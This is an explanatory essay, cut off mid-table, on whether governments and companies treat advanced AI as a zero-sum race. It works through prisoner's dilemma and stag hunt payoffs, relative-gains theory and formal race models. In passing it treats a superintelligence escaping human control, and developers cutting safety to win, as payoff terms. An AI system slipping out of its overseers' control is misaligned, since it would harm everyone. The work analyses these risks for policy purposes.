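# When governments, companies and publics see advanced AI as a zero-sum contest, and what changes that view

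## What it means to call advanced AI zero-sum

To call advanced artificial intelligence (AI) zero-sum is to treat it as a contest in which whatever one side gains, the other loses. People usually mean a contest between the United States and China, though rival companies use the same language. A government that accepts this description has little reason to slow down, share safety research or negotiate limits, because it would count any benefit to its rival as a loss. It would have reasons to consider all three if it thought both sides could gain.

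Race framing, which describes AI development as a race that one rival will win, is now common in American politics. In its 2024 annual report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue against such a race and quote President Donald Trump's summary of the opposite view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

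Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at mental work. Transformative AI, a broader term, covers any AI powerful enough to change the economy and the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did. The choice of term affects the argument. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) write about superintelligence because the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest there. If AI instead spread gradually through many economies, as the machines of the industrial revolution did, they expect rivals could stay roughly level in military strength.

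### What the payoffs add up to

The term zero-sum comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists give each player a payoff for each outcome, a number for how much the player wants it. A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Any other fixed total is equivalent, because it doesn't change how they should play. The players then have no interest in common. A situation is positive-sum if both sides can gain at once compared with some alternative, and winner-take-all if the first or best competitor gets nearly the whole prize. The numbers below are invented, and country A's payoff comes first in each pair.

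| Outcome | Zero-sum | Positive-sum | Winner-take-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| A builds it first | 5, −5 | 6, 4 | 10, 0 |
| B builds it first | −5, 5 | 4, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Neither builds it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| An accident ruins both | no such outcome | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |

In the zero-sum column, any change that benefits A harms B by the same amount. In the positive-sum column, A and B still compete because each would rather be first, but coming second is better than having no AI at all. Winner-take-all is easy to confuse with zero-sum. If one of the two were certain to win safely, the only open question would be which one, and that question is zero-sum because the payoffs add up to 10 either way. But the choice of whether to run the contest at all, and how carefully, is not zero-sum, because A and B both want to avoid the bottom row.

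The bottom row also rules out a strictly zero-sum view of advanced AI for anyone who accepts some risk of shared catastrophe. Suppose both governments would rather carry on as they are than lose control of a system that then kills everyone. Their combined payoff is then lower in the catastrophe than in the present, whereas in a zero-sum game it would be the same in every outcome. Rescaling the payoffs doesn't change this, because both governments would still prefer the present. Even a small risk of catastrophe gives them some common interest. Only a government that cared solely about relative gains, meaning its gains compared with its rival's, could count mutual ruin as neither a gain nor a loss.

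*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race between two countries to build superintelligence, and treats the winner's advantage separately from the danger. The winner's advantage, W, is how much better off the first developer is than the runner-up, from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner-take-all). C is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both countries. It is measured against the benefit of winning safely, which is set at 1, and can be higher than that. Both countries can therefore prefer to call off the race even when W is at its maximum.

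### Two games that are not zero-sum

A common interest does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. The best-known illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher came to it at the RAND Corporation in 1950 because they were interested in games where one player's gain is not always another's loss. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the following payoffs to show how advocates of racing see the choice.

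| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. So A races either way, B reasons the same way, and each gets 2 when both could have had 3. The payoffs add up to 6 if both hold back and 4 otherwise, so the game is not zero-sum.

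The top left cell is easy to overlook. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by the political scientist Jervis (1978), quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a railway towards the Persian–Afghan border. In the memo, W. G. Nicholson considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded in favour of building. He never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and Jervis thought this omission strongly biased the analysis.

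In the stag hunt, named after a passage in Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt stag only if they expect the other to do the same. Game theorists also call this a trust dilemma or an assurance game. The following payoffs come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with "hold back" replacing "hunt stag" and "race" replacing "hunt hare".

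| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable because neither side gains by changing course alone, but both sides prefer mutual restraint. The two sides' combined payoffs range from 3 to 8, so the stag hunt is not zero-sum either. The outcome depends on how far A trusts B. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3 from racing, so A should hold back only if *p* is above three-quarters.

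With other payoffs, A needs much less trust that B will hold back. Katzke and Futerman, who think a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, give each side 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table matches their description only if one reads the column player's payoff first.) If B holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so A should hold back if *p* is above one-ninth.

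A player who mistakes a stag hunt for a zero-sum game will play it badly. Against an opponent whose every gain is your loss, it makes sense to choose the move whose worst result is least bad, because a rational opponent will try to bring that result about. In the stag hunt, the same rule always leads you to hunt the hare, even though the other hunter would be happy to see you do well. Psychologists use the term zero-sum thinking for the tendency to judge that one party's gain must be another's loss, whether or not it is, as when a student wrongly assumes that the teacher grades on a curve. If the other hunter expects this mistake, it makes sense for them to hunt a hare too. The belief that the partner would not cooperate is then self-fulfilling, because it was false or undecided when people adopted it and became true because they acted on it.

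AI rivals face a prisoner's dilemma if a government that was sure of its rival's restraint would still rather race alone, and a stag hunt if it would rather hold back too. Making a shared race more dangerous does not by itself change that preference. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff of a shared race from 2 to 1 to allow for catastrophic risks, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. For it to become a stag hunt, the danger must also make racing alone worse than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman argue that it would, since a country racing alone could still provoke a war, lose control of its own system or wreck its own democracy.

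Real states also face what Jervis calls the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy was a threat to every country with a coast or colonies, whatever the British intended.

### Three beliefs in one phrase

Someone who calls AI zero-sum may have any of these beliefs in mind:

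- The first developer will keep the gains.
- The rival is already racing.
- Losing to the rival would be worse than an accident that harms everyone.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make similar distinctions. They find that the case for racing assumes, among other things, that control of AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, and that some other country is racing or soon will be. They question both assumptions. The first is a forecast about technology and power, while the second concerns what particular people in another country are doing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, since they do not see the secrecy and controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, but they warn that talk of a race could push China into one.

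How bad defeat would be compared with disaster is largely a value judgement. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the role of this ranking with an example. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence would escape control and threaten human survival. If they don't build it, they see a 20% chance that China will, leading to either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. Leaders who consider those two outcomes equally bad will choose to build, because 10% is the smaller risk.

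If a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping, which the example does not assume, then not building carries a 2% risk of extinction and an 18% risk of domination. Building is then the worse choice for anyone who thinks domination is less than about 44% as bad as extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton gave much more weight to avoiding extinction. Discussing the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the end of mankind.

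Some people hold one of these beliefs without the others. Rendall and colleagues take seriously the possibility that the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest, but they doubt that China is racing for it and think the danger to human survival is a reason not to race. An official could instead be convinced by intelligence reports that China is racing, but expect every advance to leak to competitors within months and consider a Chinese lead far better than an uncontrolled AI.

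The beliefs also affect different parts of the payoff tables. Believing that the first developer keeps the gains widens the gap between racing alone and holding back alone (4 against 0 in the prisoner's dilemma). Believing that the rival is racing lowers *p*. The ranking of defeat against disaster affects whether holding back alone is worse than a shared race and its risks. It is worse in both tables above, but if that order is reversed, the prisoner's dilemma becomes the game of chicken, in which, as Jervis explains, a player who expects the other to defect does best to give way. Data on how fast competitors catch up could therefore change someone's view of the prize without changing their view of China, but no data will settle how bad defeat is compared with extinction.

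### Whose beliefs, and how anyone could know them

Beliefs about AI are held by the people in countries and companies, and those people differ. Government officials decide on export controls, subsidies and treaties. Company leaders decide how fast to build and what to tell the officials. Researchers supply forecasts that both groups use, and members of the public vote and answer polls. These people do not all have the same rival in mind. A chief executive who talks about China may be thinking mostly about a competing company in the same city. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2024) describes simulation games in which races arose between companies alone, between companies backed by states, and directly between states.

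People can also call AI a race without believing it is one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that OpenAI has argued against some regulations, including rules on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt the United States in its race with China. The company would have had a motive to say this whether or not its leaders believed it. Rendall and colleagues think some people who promote the race story probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the Chinese threat. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

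A state can also have an incentive to sound more cooperative than it is. On Jervis's analysis, a state that wants its rival to cooperate should understate what it would gain by exploiting the rival and emphasize what it would gain from cooperation. A conciliatory speech is therefore no more reliable than a belligerent one as evidence of what a state really thinks.

A government's actions give some evidence of whether it believes what it says. Rendall and colleagues point out that the US government has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 to China under certain conditions. This suggests that the government may not be convinced it is in a race for dominance, although commercial pressure could also explain the decisions.

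Few studies measure these beliefs directly. Senior officials are hard to survey, and when they speak on the record they have an audience to persuade. Ordinary people are easier to reach, but a "yes" to a question such as whether their country should win the AI race could rest on any of the three beliefs. Researchers therefore often rely on indirect evidence. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on the perceived rather than the actual danger, and ask whether the perceived harm from losing control is rising. Their evidence is expert statements, government actions and polls, including a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. The poll measured public concern, but the officials who would have to agree to a pause may see the risk quite differently. It also didn't measure how much of the prize those officials expect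 the winner to keep.

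## When rivals count each other's gains as losses

A deal on AI that would leave both the United States and China better off could still fail if one of them thought the other would gain more. Two schools of international relations scholars, neoliberal institutionalists and realists, argued over this problem in the 1980s and 1990s. Both accepted that states live in anarchy, meaning no higher authority can make them keep their promises. Neoliberal institutionalists thought states could often cooperate anyway, with help from international institutions. Realists thought anarchy forces each state to watch its relative gains, since a partner that grows stronger today may become a threat later.

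Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, made the realist case. On his account, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes at length, a state's basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their position relative to its own. Grieco expressed this as a formula:

U = V − k(R − V)

V is the state's own gain from a deal, R is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. U is what the deal is worth to the state once it has taken the gap into account. (Grieco wrote the rival's gain as W, a letter that here stands for the winner's advantage.)

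Suppose a deal would bring country A a gain of 10 and country B a gain of 14. If A counts each unit of B's extra gain as a loss of k, the deal is worth 10 − 4k to A, which is zero when k is 2.5. If k is higher, A refuses the deal, even though it would gain 10. The table assumes that B has the same k.

| k | Worth to A, which gains 10 | Worth to B, which gains 14 | Most B could gain before A refuses |
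|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 | no limit |
| 1 | 6 | 18 | 20 |
| 2.5 | 0 | 24 | 14 |
| 10 | −30 | 54 | 11 |
| 100 | −390 | 414 | 10.1 |

The two values add up to 24 in every row, but the gap between them grows. Dividing both sides' payoffs by the same number doesn't change how either should play. If we divide the last row by 100, we get −3.9 and 4.14, which add up to only 0.24. As k grows, the rescaled total approaches zero, so the game approaches a zero-sum one.

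The contest never becomes completely zero-sum, because equal gains or equal losses leave no gap between the countries. A and B would both accept 12 each however high k was, so B could rescue the deal by transferring 2 to A. A catastrophe in which each country loses 10 is still worth −10 to both.

The value of k does affect how the catastrophe compares with defeat. In the positive-sum game above, if B builds advanced AI first, A gets 4 and B gets 6, an outcome A values at 4 − 2k. Once k is above 2, A would rather nobody built it, and once k is above 7, A would rather both countries were ruined than have B build it first.

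A concern for relative gains can also turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. In the first stag hunt above, Grieco's formula raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 3 + 3k, because the other side gets nothing. Once k is above one-third, this exceeds the 4 from mutual restraint, and A does better by racing whatever B does. Katzke and Futerman's version, in which mutual restraint pays far more than racing alone, remains a stag hunt until k reaches 4. But as k rises, B must be more likely to hold back for restraint to be A's better choice. The chance must be above one in nine at k = 0 and above one in three at k = 1.

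Lieshout points out that the formula allows more cooperation than Grieco's own prose does. Grieco wrote that a state will refuse or limit cooperation if it believes its partners are gaining relatively more. But under the formula, if a state with a k of 0.7 gains 25 while its partner gains 60, the deal is worth 25 − 0.7 × 35, or 0.5, to that state. Because this value is above zero, the state accepts, even though its partner gains more than twice as much.

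Lieshout also objects that Grieco compares the two sides' gains with each other but neglects what would happen without a deal, and this objection matters more for AI. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Similarly, if failing to agree would bring a disaster worth −10 to each side, A should accept the deal in the table until k passes 5, twice the earlier limit.

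### When a lead can become force

All states always live in anarchy, so anarchy alone can't explain why k would be high in one case and low in another. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) looked for the answer in the constraints that states face. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains his approach by analogy with economics. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it has a monopoly or many competitors. It behaves differently in the two cases because its market is different.

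On Powell's account, relative gains matter when a rival could use its lead to attack at an acceptable cost. This could affect a country that cares only about its own wealth, as in this invented example. Countries A and B each start with 20 units of wealth, and a deal would raise A to 30 and B to 34. Either can then attack. The winner takes all the wealth, and each side pays the cost of the war. The richer side has a 75% chance of winning, and if the two are equally rich, each has a 50% chance.

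If war takes 10 from each side, B expects 48 − 10 = 38 from attacking after the deal and 34 from peace, so it would attack and leave A with an expected 16 − 10 = 6. Without the deal, neither side would attack and A would keep its 20, so A refuses. If war takes 20 from each side, B expects only 28 from attacking, so it leaves A alone and A can safely sign. A has the same preferences in both cases, but when war takes less from each side, A acts as if it had a high k.

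In his reply in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons to care about relative gains. For instance, a stronger rival might dictate terms of trade without threatening war.

Some goods also leave no room for joint gains. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* argues that when two states divide something such as territory, better terms for one always mean worse terms for the other. Goodwill may follow, as it did after China and India's 1993 border agreement, but India still got less than it wanted. AI could affect both goods of this kind, such as dominance over a region, and goods that countries can share, such as new medicines.

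The neoliberals' best argument for cooperation is that players who meet repeatedly have a reason not to cheat. The same post points out that this argument has a limit, because there may be no next round if one player can eliminate the other. A decisive strategic advantage would let its holder do that.

Under Powell's theory, then, much depends on whether a country could turn an AI lead into conquest. The political scientist James Fearon considers this in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He doubts that AGI would help anyone take much territory from a nuclear-armed state. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so it can deter invasion even if it would lose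 a conventional war. North Korea has about 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, Fearon argues, enormous economic growth from AGI would not give a country a meaningful military advantage over a nuclear rival.

To escape this, a country would need either a first strike that destroyed all its rival's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence. Fearon thinks AGI is unlikely to provide either. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stocks at the same time. That would take thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test in advance, and the rival could add decoys. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop bombs smuggled into the country.

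If Fearon is right, using force against a nuclear power will remain so dangerous that neither the United States nor China needs to fear conquest, which gives both less reason for a high k. But he allows that AGI could help a country defeat a non-nuclear opponent or seize marginal territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also thinks the two countries may share an interest in keeping AI-designed biological and chemical weapons away from terrorists, much as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons.

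These are judgements about technology nobody has built yet. Fearon doubts that trying to define superintelligence is useful, since we can't currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House volume, argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AGI matter more for deterrence than how soon it arrives or what it can do. Rendall and colleagues add that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. A government that wrongly expected AI to neutralise its nuclear weapons would, from its own point of view, have good reason to treat a rival's progress as a loss.

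### Two rivals or many

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern for relative gains is strongest between two states and weakens as their number grows. The deal that brings A 10 and B 14 leaves A 4 behind if B is its only rival. A third country, C, that has no part in the deal and gains nothing would lower the rivals' average gain to 7. If A compares its gain with that average, it comes out 3 ahead and should sign however high its k is. With a fourth country that also gains nothing, the average drops below 5. If A refused, it would avoid falling behind B but give up its lead over the other countries, and it would do worse still if C took its place in the deal.

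In the 1993 exchange, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal responded with another proof meant to show that his main result did not depend on those assumptions. But the simple example here does depend on A caring equally about all its rivals. If more than about 71% of A's concern is about B, A again counts itself as falling behind. Two countries that lead the rest of the world in AI could easily be that concerned about each other.

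An agreement with more members is also harder to police. Lieshout notes that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for its members to notice when one of them fails to do its part. A pact among twenty countries with advanced AI might cause less worry about relative gains than one between two, but cheating would be harder to detect.

### A rivalry coefficient for AI

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a similar idea to AI. They define a country's security as its own AI capability minus ψ (psi) times its rival's capability, and call ψ the rivalry coefficient. This coefficient is mathematically close to Grieco's k, but on a different scale. Dividing his formula by 1 + k gives V − [k/(1 + k)]R, so ψ plays the role of k/(1 + k). A k of 2.5 corresponds to a ψ of about 0.71, and a ψ of 1 makes the contest fully zero-sum. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman use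 a related quantity, "enmity", in their model of an AI race.

Catalini and colleagues argue that rivalry puts the two countries in a prisoner's dilemma. If one slows down to make its AI safer, it falls behind the other, so both reduce alignment (how well AI systems do what people intend) to the lowest workable level. They make the same argument about competing AI companies.

The formula doesn't support this conclusion on its own. Neither country controls its rival's capability, so each would maximise its own even if ψ were zero. They neglect safety because the formula leaves out the harm from accidents, not because they are rivals. There is also no dilemma if ψ is below 1. When both countries have the same capability, each one's security is that capability multiplied by 1 − ψ, so by this measure both are better off if both race than if neither does.

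Rivalry does make a difference once the harm from accidents is counted. Suppose that skipping a safety test would raise A's capability by 2 but create a danger that harms each country by 5. A's net gain is −3 and B's is −5, so by Grieco's formula skipping the test is worth −3 + 2k to A. A therefore runs the test if k is below 1.5 and skips it if k is higher. If both countries skip their tests, each ends up with −8. Catalini and colleagues assume a value for ψ above zero without measuring it, so their paper doesn't show which side of such a threshold real governments are on.

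### What the theories predict about AI

If Powell is right, the more useful people expect a lead in AI to be in war, the more they should see AI as zero-sum. An American official should then worry more about Chinese progress in missile targeting or cyber weapons than about equal progress in medical AI. Someone persuaded by Fearon should worry less about both, except where Taiwan or a non-nuclear country is at stake.

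Snidal's argument implies that zero-sum beliefs should be stronger when two countries dominate AI than when several are roughly level, and stronger in those two countries than elsewhere. Lieshout argues that states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities differ. If so, zero-sum beliefs should be stronger in a close contest than in a lopsided one.

Hostility should also make a state more sensitive to another's gains, because an enemy is more likely than an ally to use its lead against it. Grieco thought this sensitivity, which he called k, was above zero even between allies, so a French AI breakthrough should worry Washington slightly and a Chinese one much more. America's response to the industrial policy of its ally Japan is a historical test of this idea.

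Even a hostile government might not mind coming second if it expected to catch up. In the RAND and Perry World House volume, Mueller suggests that Chinese leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, expecting China to put the technology to better use. They would then want to spy on American laboratories, and attacking the laboratories might disrupt the work they hoped to learn from.

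These predictions are hard to test from rejected agreements alone. A government might turn down joint safety research because it has a high k, expects the other side to cheat, or sees little to gain. Changing the terms would help separate these explanations. A government with a high k should accept once the gains are equal, whereas one that expects cheating should still refuse. Researchers also need separate evidence of how useful a government expects AI to be in war and how hostile it thinks its rival is. Otherwise they will infer a high k from the refusal and then use it to explain the same refusal.

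## Models of how the expected prize decides whether rivals race

Rivals may race because they are sensitive to each other's gains, but also because of the size of the prize for coming first. Since 2013, several researchers have built mathematical models of how that prize affects the choice between speed and safety. The models start from what the players expect to win or lose and work out what rational players would do, but they don't measure what real governments expect.

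### Enmity and safety

This line of work began with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

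The model represents the prize with a number called enmity, *e*. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − *e* to each of the others, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Despite the name, a team with no ill will towards its rivals would also have an *e* of 1 if it expected the winner to keep everything and thought that getting nothing was as bad as a disaster.

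Suppose *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level, *s*, and nobody knows anyone's capability. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to that team, because the winner's AI works with probability *s* and success is worth *e* (the enmity) more to the winner than to anyone else. But the team would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*), so higher enmity means lower safety. With two teams and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one-half if *e* is 1 and takes full precautions if *e* is 0.5.

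What the teams know also affects the risk. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams when μ is 1:

| What each team knows | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every row, and teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own. If they know both capabilities, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. Suppose *e* is 0.8 and the leader is 0.4 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can draw level only by dropping its own to 0.1, for a payoff of at most 0.1. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.1 to that team (0.2 × 0.5). If the leader were any more careful, the other team would do better to lower its safety level and overtake.

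In this model, more rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because a team that would rarely have won has little to lose by taking risks. When *e* is 0.5 and teams have no knowledge of capabilities, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 0 to 60%. Snidal, by contrast, expected concern about relative gains to weaken as the number of rivals grows.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, use the same model to study the effect of a smaller prize. Under a windfall clause, AI developers promise in advance to donate a large share of enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner in the last example must give away half, and every team values the donated half at 0.6 of what it would be worth to the winner. A safe win is then worth 0.8 and a safe loss 0.4. Losing is now half as good as winning, up from a fifth, so the teams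 behave as if *e* were 0.5. The leader can raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.8. Its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and the other team's rises from 0.1 to 0.32.

This works only if the teams believe the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts and keep the money. A rival that expected this would still behave as if *e* were 0.8.

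### When the prize outweighs the danger

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that gets there first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the risk of catastrophe.

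Accelerating while the rival stays at baseline raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(A − B). If this gain exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. If it is less than *c*, the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable.

Suppose A is 10, B is 4 and *x* is 25%. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 0.25 × 6, or 1.5, so if *c* is 2 the countries can hold back together. Now suppose both governments come to believe that the runner-up will get nothing, so B falls to 0. Accelerating alone is then worth an extra 2.5, which is more than *c*, and the countries can no longer hold back together, even though the danger hasn't changed.

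The cost *c* does not affect the choice of a country whose rival is already accelerating. With the original numbers, that country gets 7 − *c* if it also accelerates and 5.5 − *c* if it stays at baseline. It accelerates however large *c* is, because *c* is subtracted from both payoffs. Mutual acceleration is therefore always stable in this model, even when both countries would much prefer mutual restraint.

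In a second version, the countries choose again each round until one of them develops AGI, and they earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime, so their beliefs about timing also matter. With the same prizes but *c* lowered to 1, accelerating alone would be worth an extra 0.5 if AGI arrived that round. If the chance of this is 10% per round, countries that must each stick to one pace can hold back as long as the baseline pace earns at least 0.06 more per round from ordinary AI than accelerating alone. If the chance is 90%, the baseline pace must earn 4.5 more, because a government that expects AGI very soon has almost no future income from ordinary AI to protect.

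If countries can also punish any breach by accelerating permanently, restraint becomes easier to sustain when AGI is far off. A more recent RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), begins with a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other. In this model, however, repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding AI-enabled "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Cooperation can become possible only once Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

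### Four possible worlds

Roussel and colleagues' model, which uses the winner's advantage W and the catastrophe cost C, allows a closer look at how beliefs about the prize affect racing. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, so a catastrophe can be worse than losing a winner-take-all race. *Racing to the Precipice* has the same payoffs with *e* in place of W, but it sets C to 0, which rules out that possibility.

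Each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe (*s* = 0.85), a figure that Roussel and colleagues chose after looking at surveys of AI researchers. If a country that paused wins, there is no catastrophe. The pause is temporary, so even if both pause, one eventually builds superintelligence and gets the prize.

If both countries make the same choice, the one with a lead of Δ (delta) wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)), where σ (sigma) measures uncertainty. Racing against a paused rival multiplies a country's odds of winning by exp((1 − *s*)/σ). With an *s* of 0.85 and a σ of 0.2, the multiplier is about 2.1, so a country level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 68%.

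The following payoffs are for two equal countries with these values and a C of 0.5.

| What the country and its rival do | Payoff if W = 1 | Payoff if W = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Both race | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| It pauses and the rival races | 0.27 | 0.44 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if W is 1 and a stag hunt if W is 0.7. The countries, the technology and the danger are the same in both columns, so at this C, whether restraint can hold depends only on what the countries believe about W. The game changes from one type to the other at a W of about 0.85.

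For equal countries with these values of *s* and σ, a mutual pause is stable if C is at least 1.76W − 1. That is about 0.76 if W is 1 and 0.23 if W is 0.7. A country should pause even if its rival races once C reaches 3.16W − 1, or about 2.2 and 1.2 respectively. Roussel and colleagues use thresholds like these to divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** C is too low for a pause to hold, and both countries race.
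- **Trust:** the two countries are in a stag hunt.
- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Subversion:** the leading country pauses and the laggard races.

Subversion can arise only if one country is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 80% chance of winning when both make the same choice, and C is 1. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does, because racing would add danger to a contest it will probably win anyway. The laggard joins the pause only if C is above about 1.8 when W is 1, or 0.97 when W is 0.7. So at a C of 1, the laggard races if it believes W is 1 and pauses if it believes W is 0.7, whatever the leader believes about the prize. If the United States is ahead, a pause could depend more on what Beijing expects the runner-up to get than on what Washington expects.

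Roussel and colleagues expect differences in belief between countries to matter, but don't model them. Their formulas still give an idea of the effect. Suppose C is 0.5, and one of two equal countries believes W is 0.7 while the other believes it is 1. The second country races. If the first country expects this, it can expect 0.48 from racing and 0.44 from pausing, so it races too. One government with a winner-take-all view is enough to stop a pause that the other would have kept. The first country would still pause only if it thought C was above about 1.2.

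A C of 0.5 is a mild view of catastrophe, because it makes the drop from total defeat to catastrophe half as large as the drop from victory to total defeat. At a 15% risk, any country should be willing to join a mutual pause if C is above about 5.7, whatever it believes about W and however far behind it is. Beliefs about W therefore matter most among people who consider defeat almost as bad as catastrophe, such as the officials Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worried about when they recalled "Better dead than Red". Someone who considers extinction a hundred times worse than defeat has reason to support a mutual pause even if they hold a winner-take-all view, although they may still need to be convinced that the rival will pause too.

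Confidence that speed will decide the winner also favours racing. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formulas one country always wins, so σ is closer to a measure of how much luck matters compared with speed. When W is 1, lowering σ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the C needed for a mutual pause between equal countries from 0.76 to 1.59. An official who thinks a short sprint will settle the contest has more reason to race than one who thinks the outcome is largely chance, even if they agree on the value of the prize.

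### A pause that ends the race

In August 2026, a philosophy teacher published *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* on the forum LessWrong. It responds to two people who think an agreement to stop would fail. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that any arms control deal would be extremely unstable in a tight race, because a country a few months behind might never catch up. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates, argued that deterrence could work only if the chance of doom were well above 50%.

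In the post's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds superintelligence. If one side builds it and keeps control, the builder wins and the other loses by the same amount. If the builder loses control, both get the doom payoff. If both sides build, each has an equal chance of getting there first. The table uses a payoff of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for doom.

| What a side and its rival do | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
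|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
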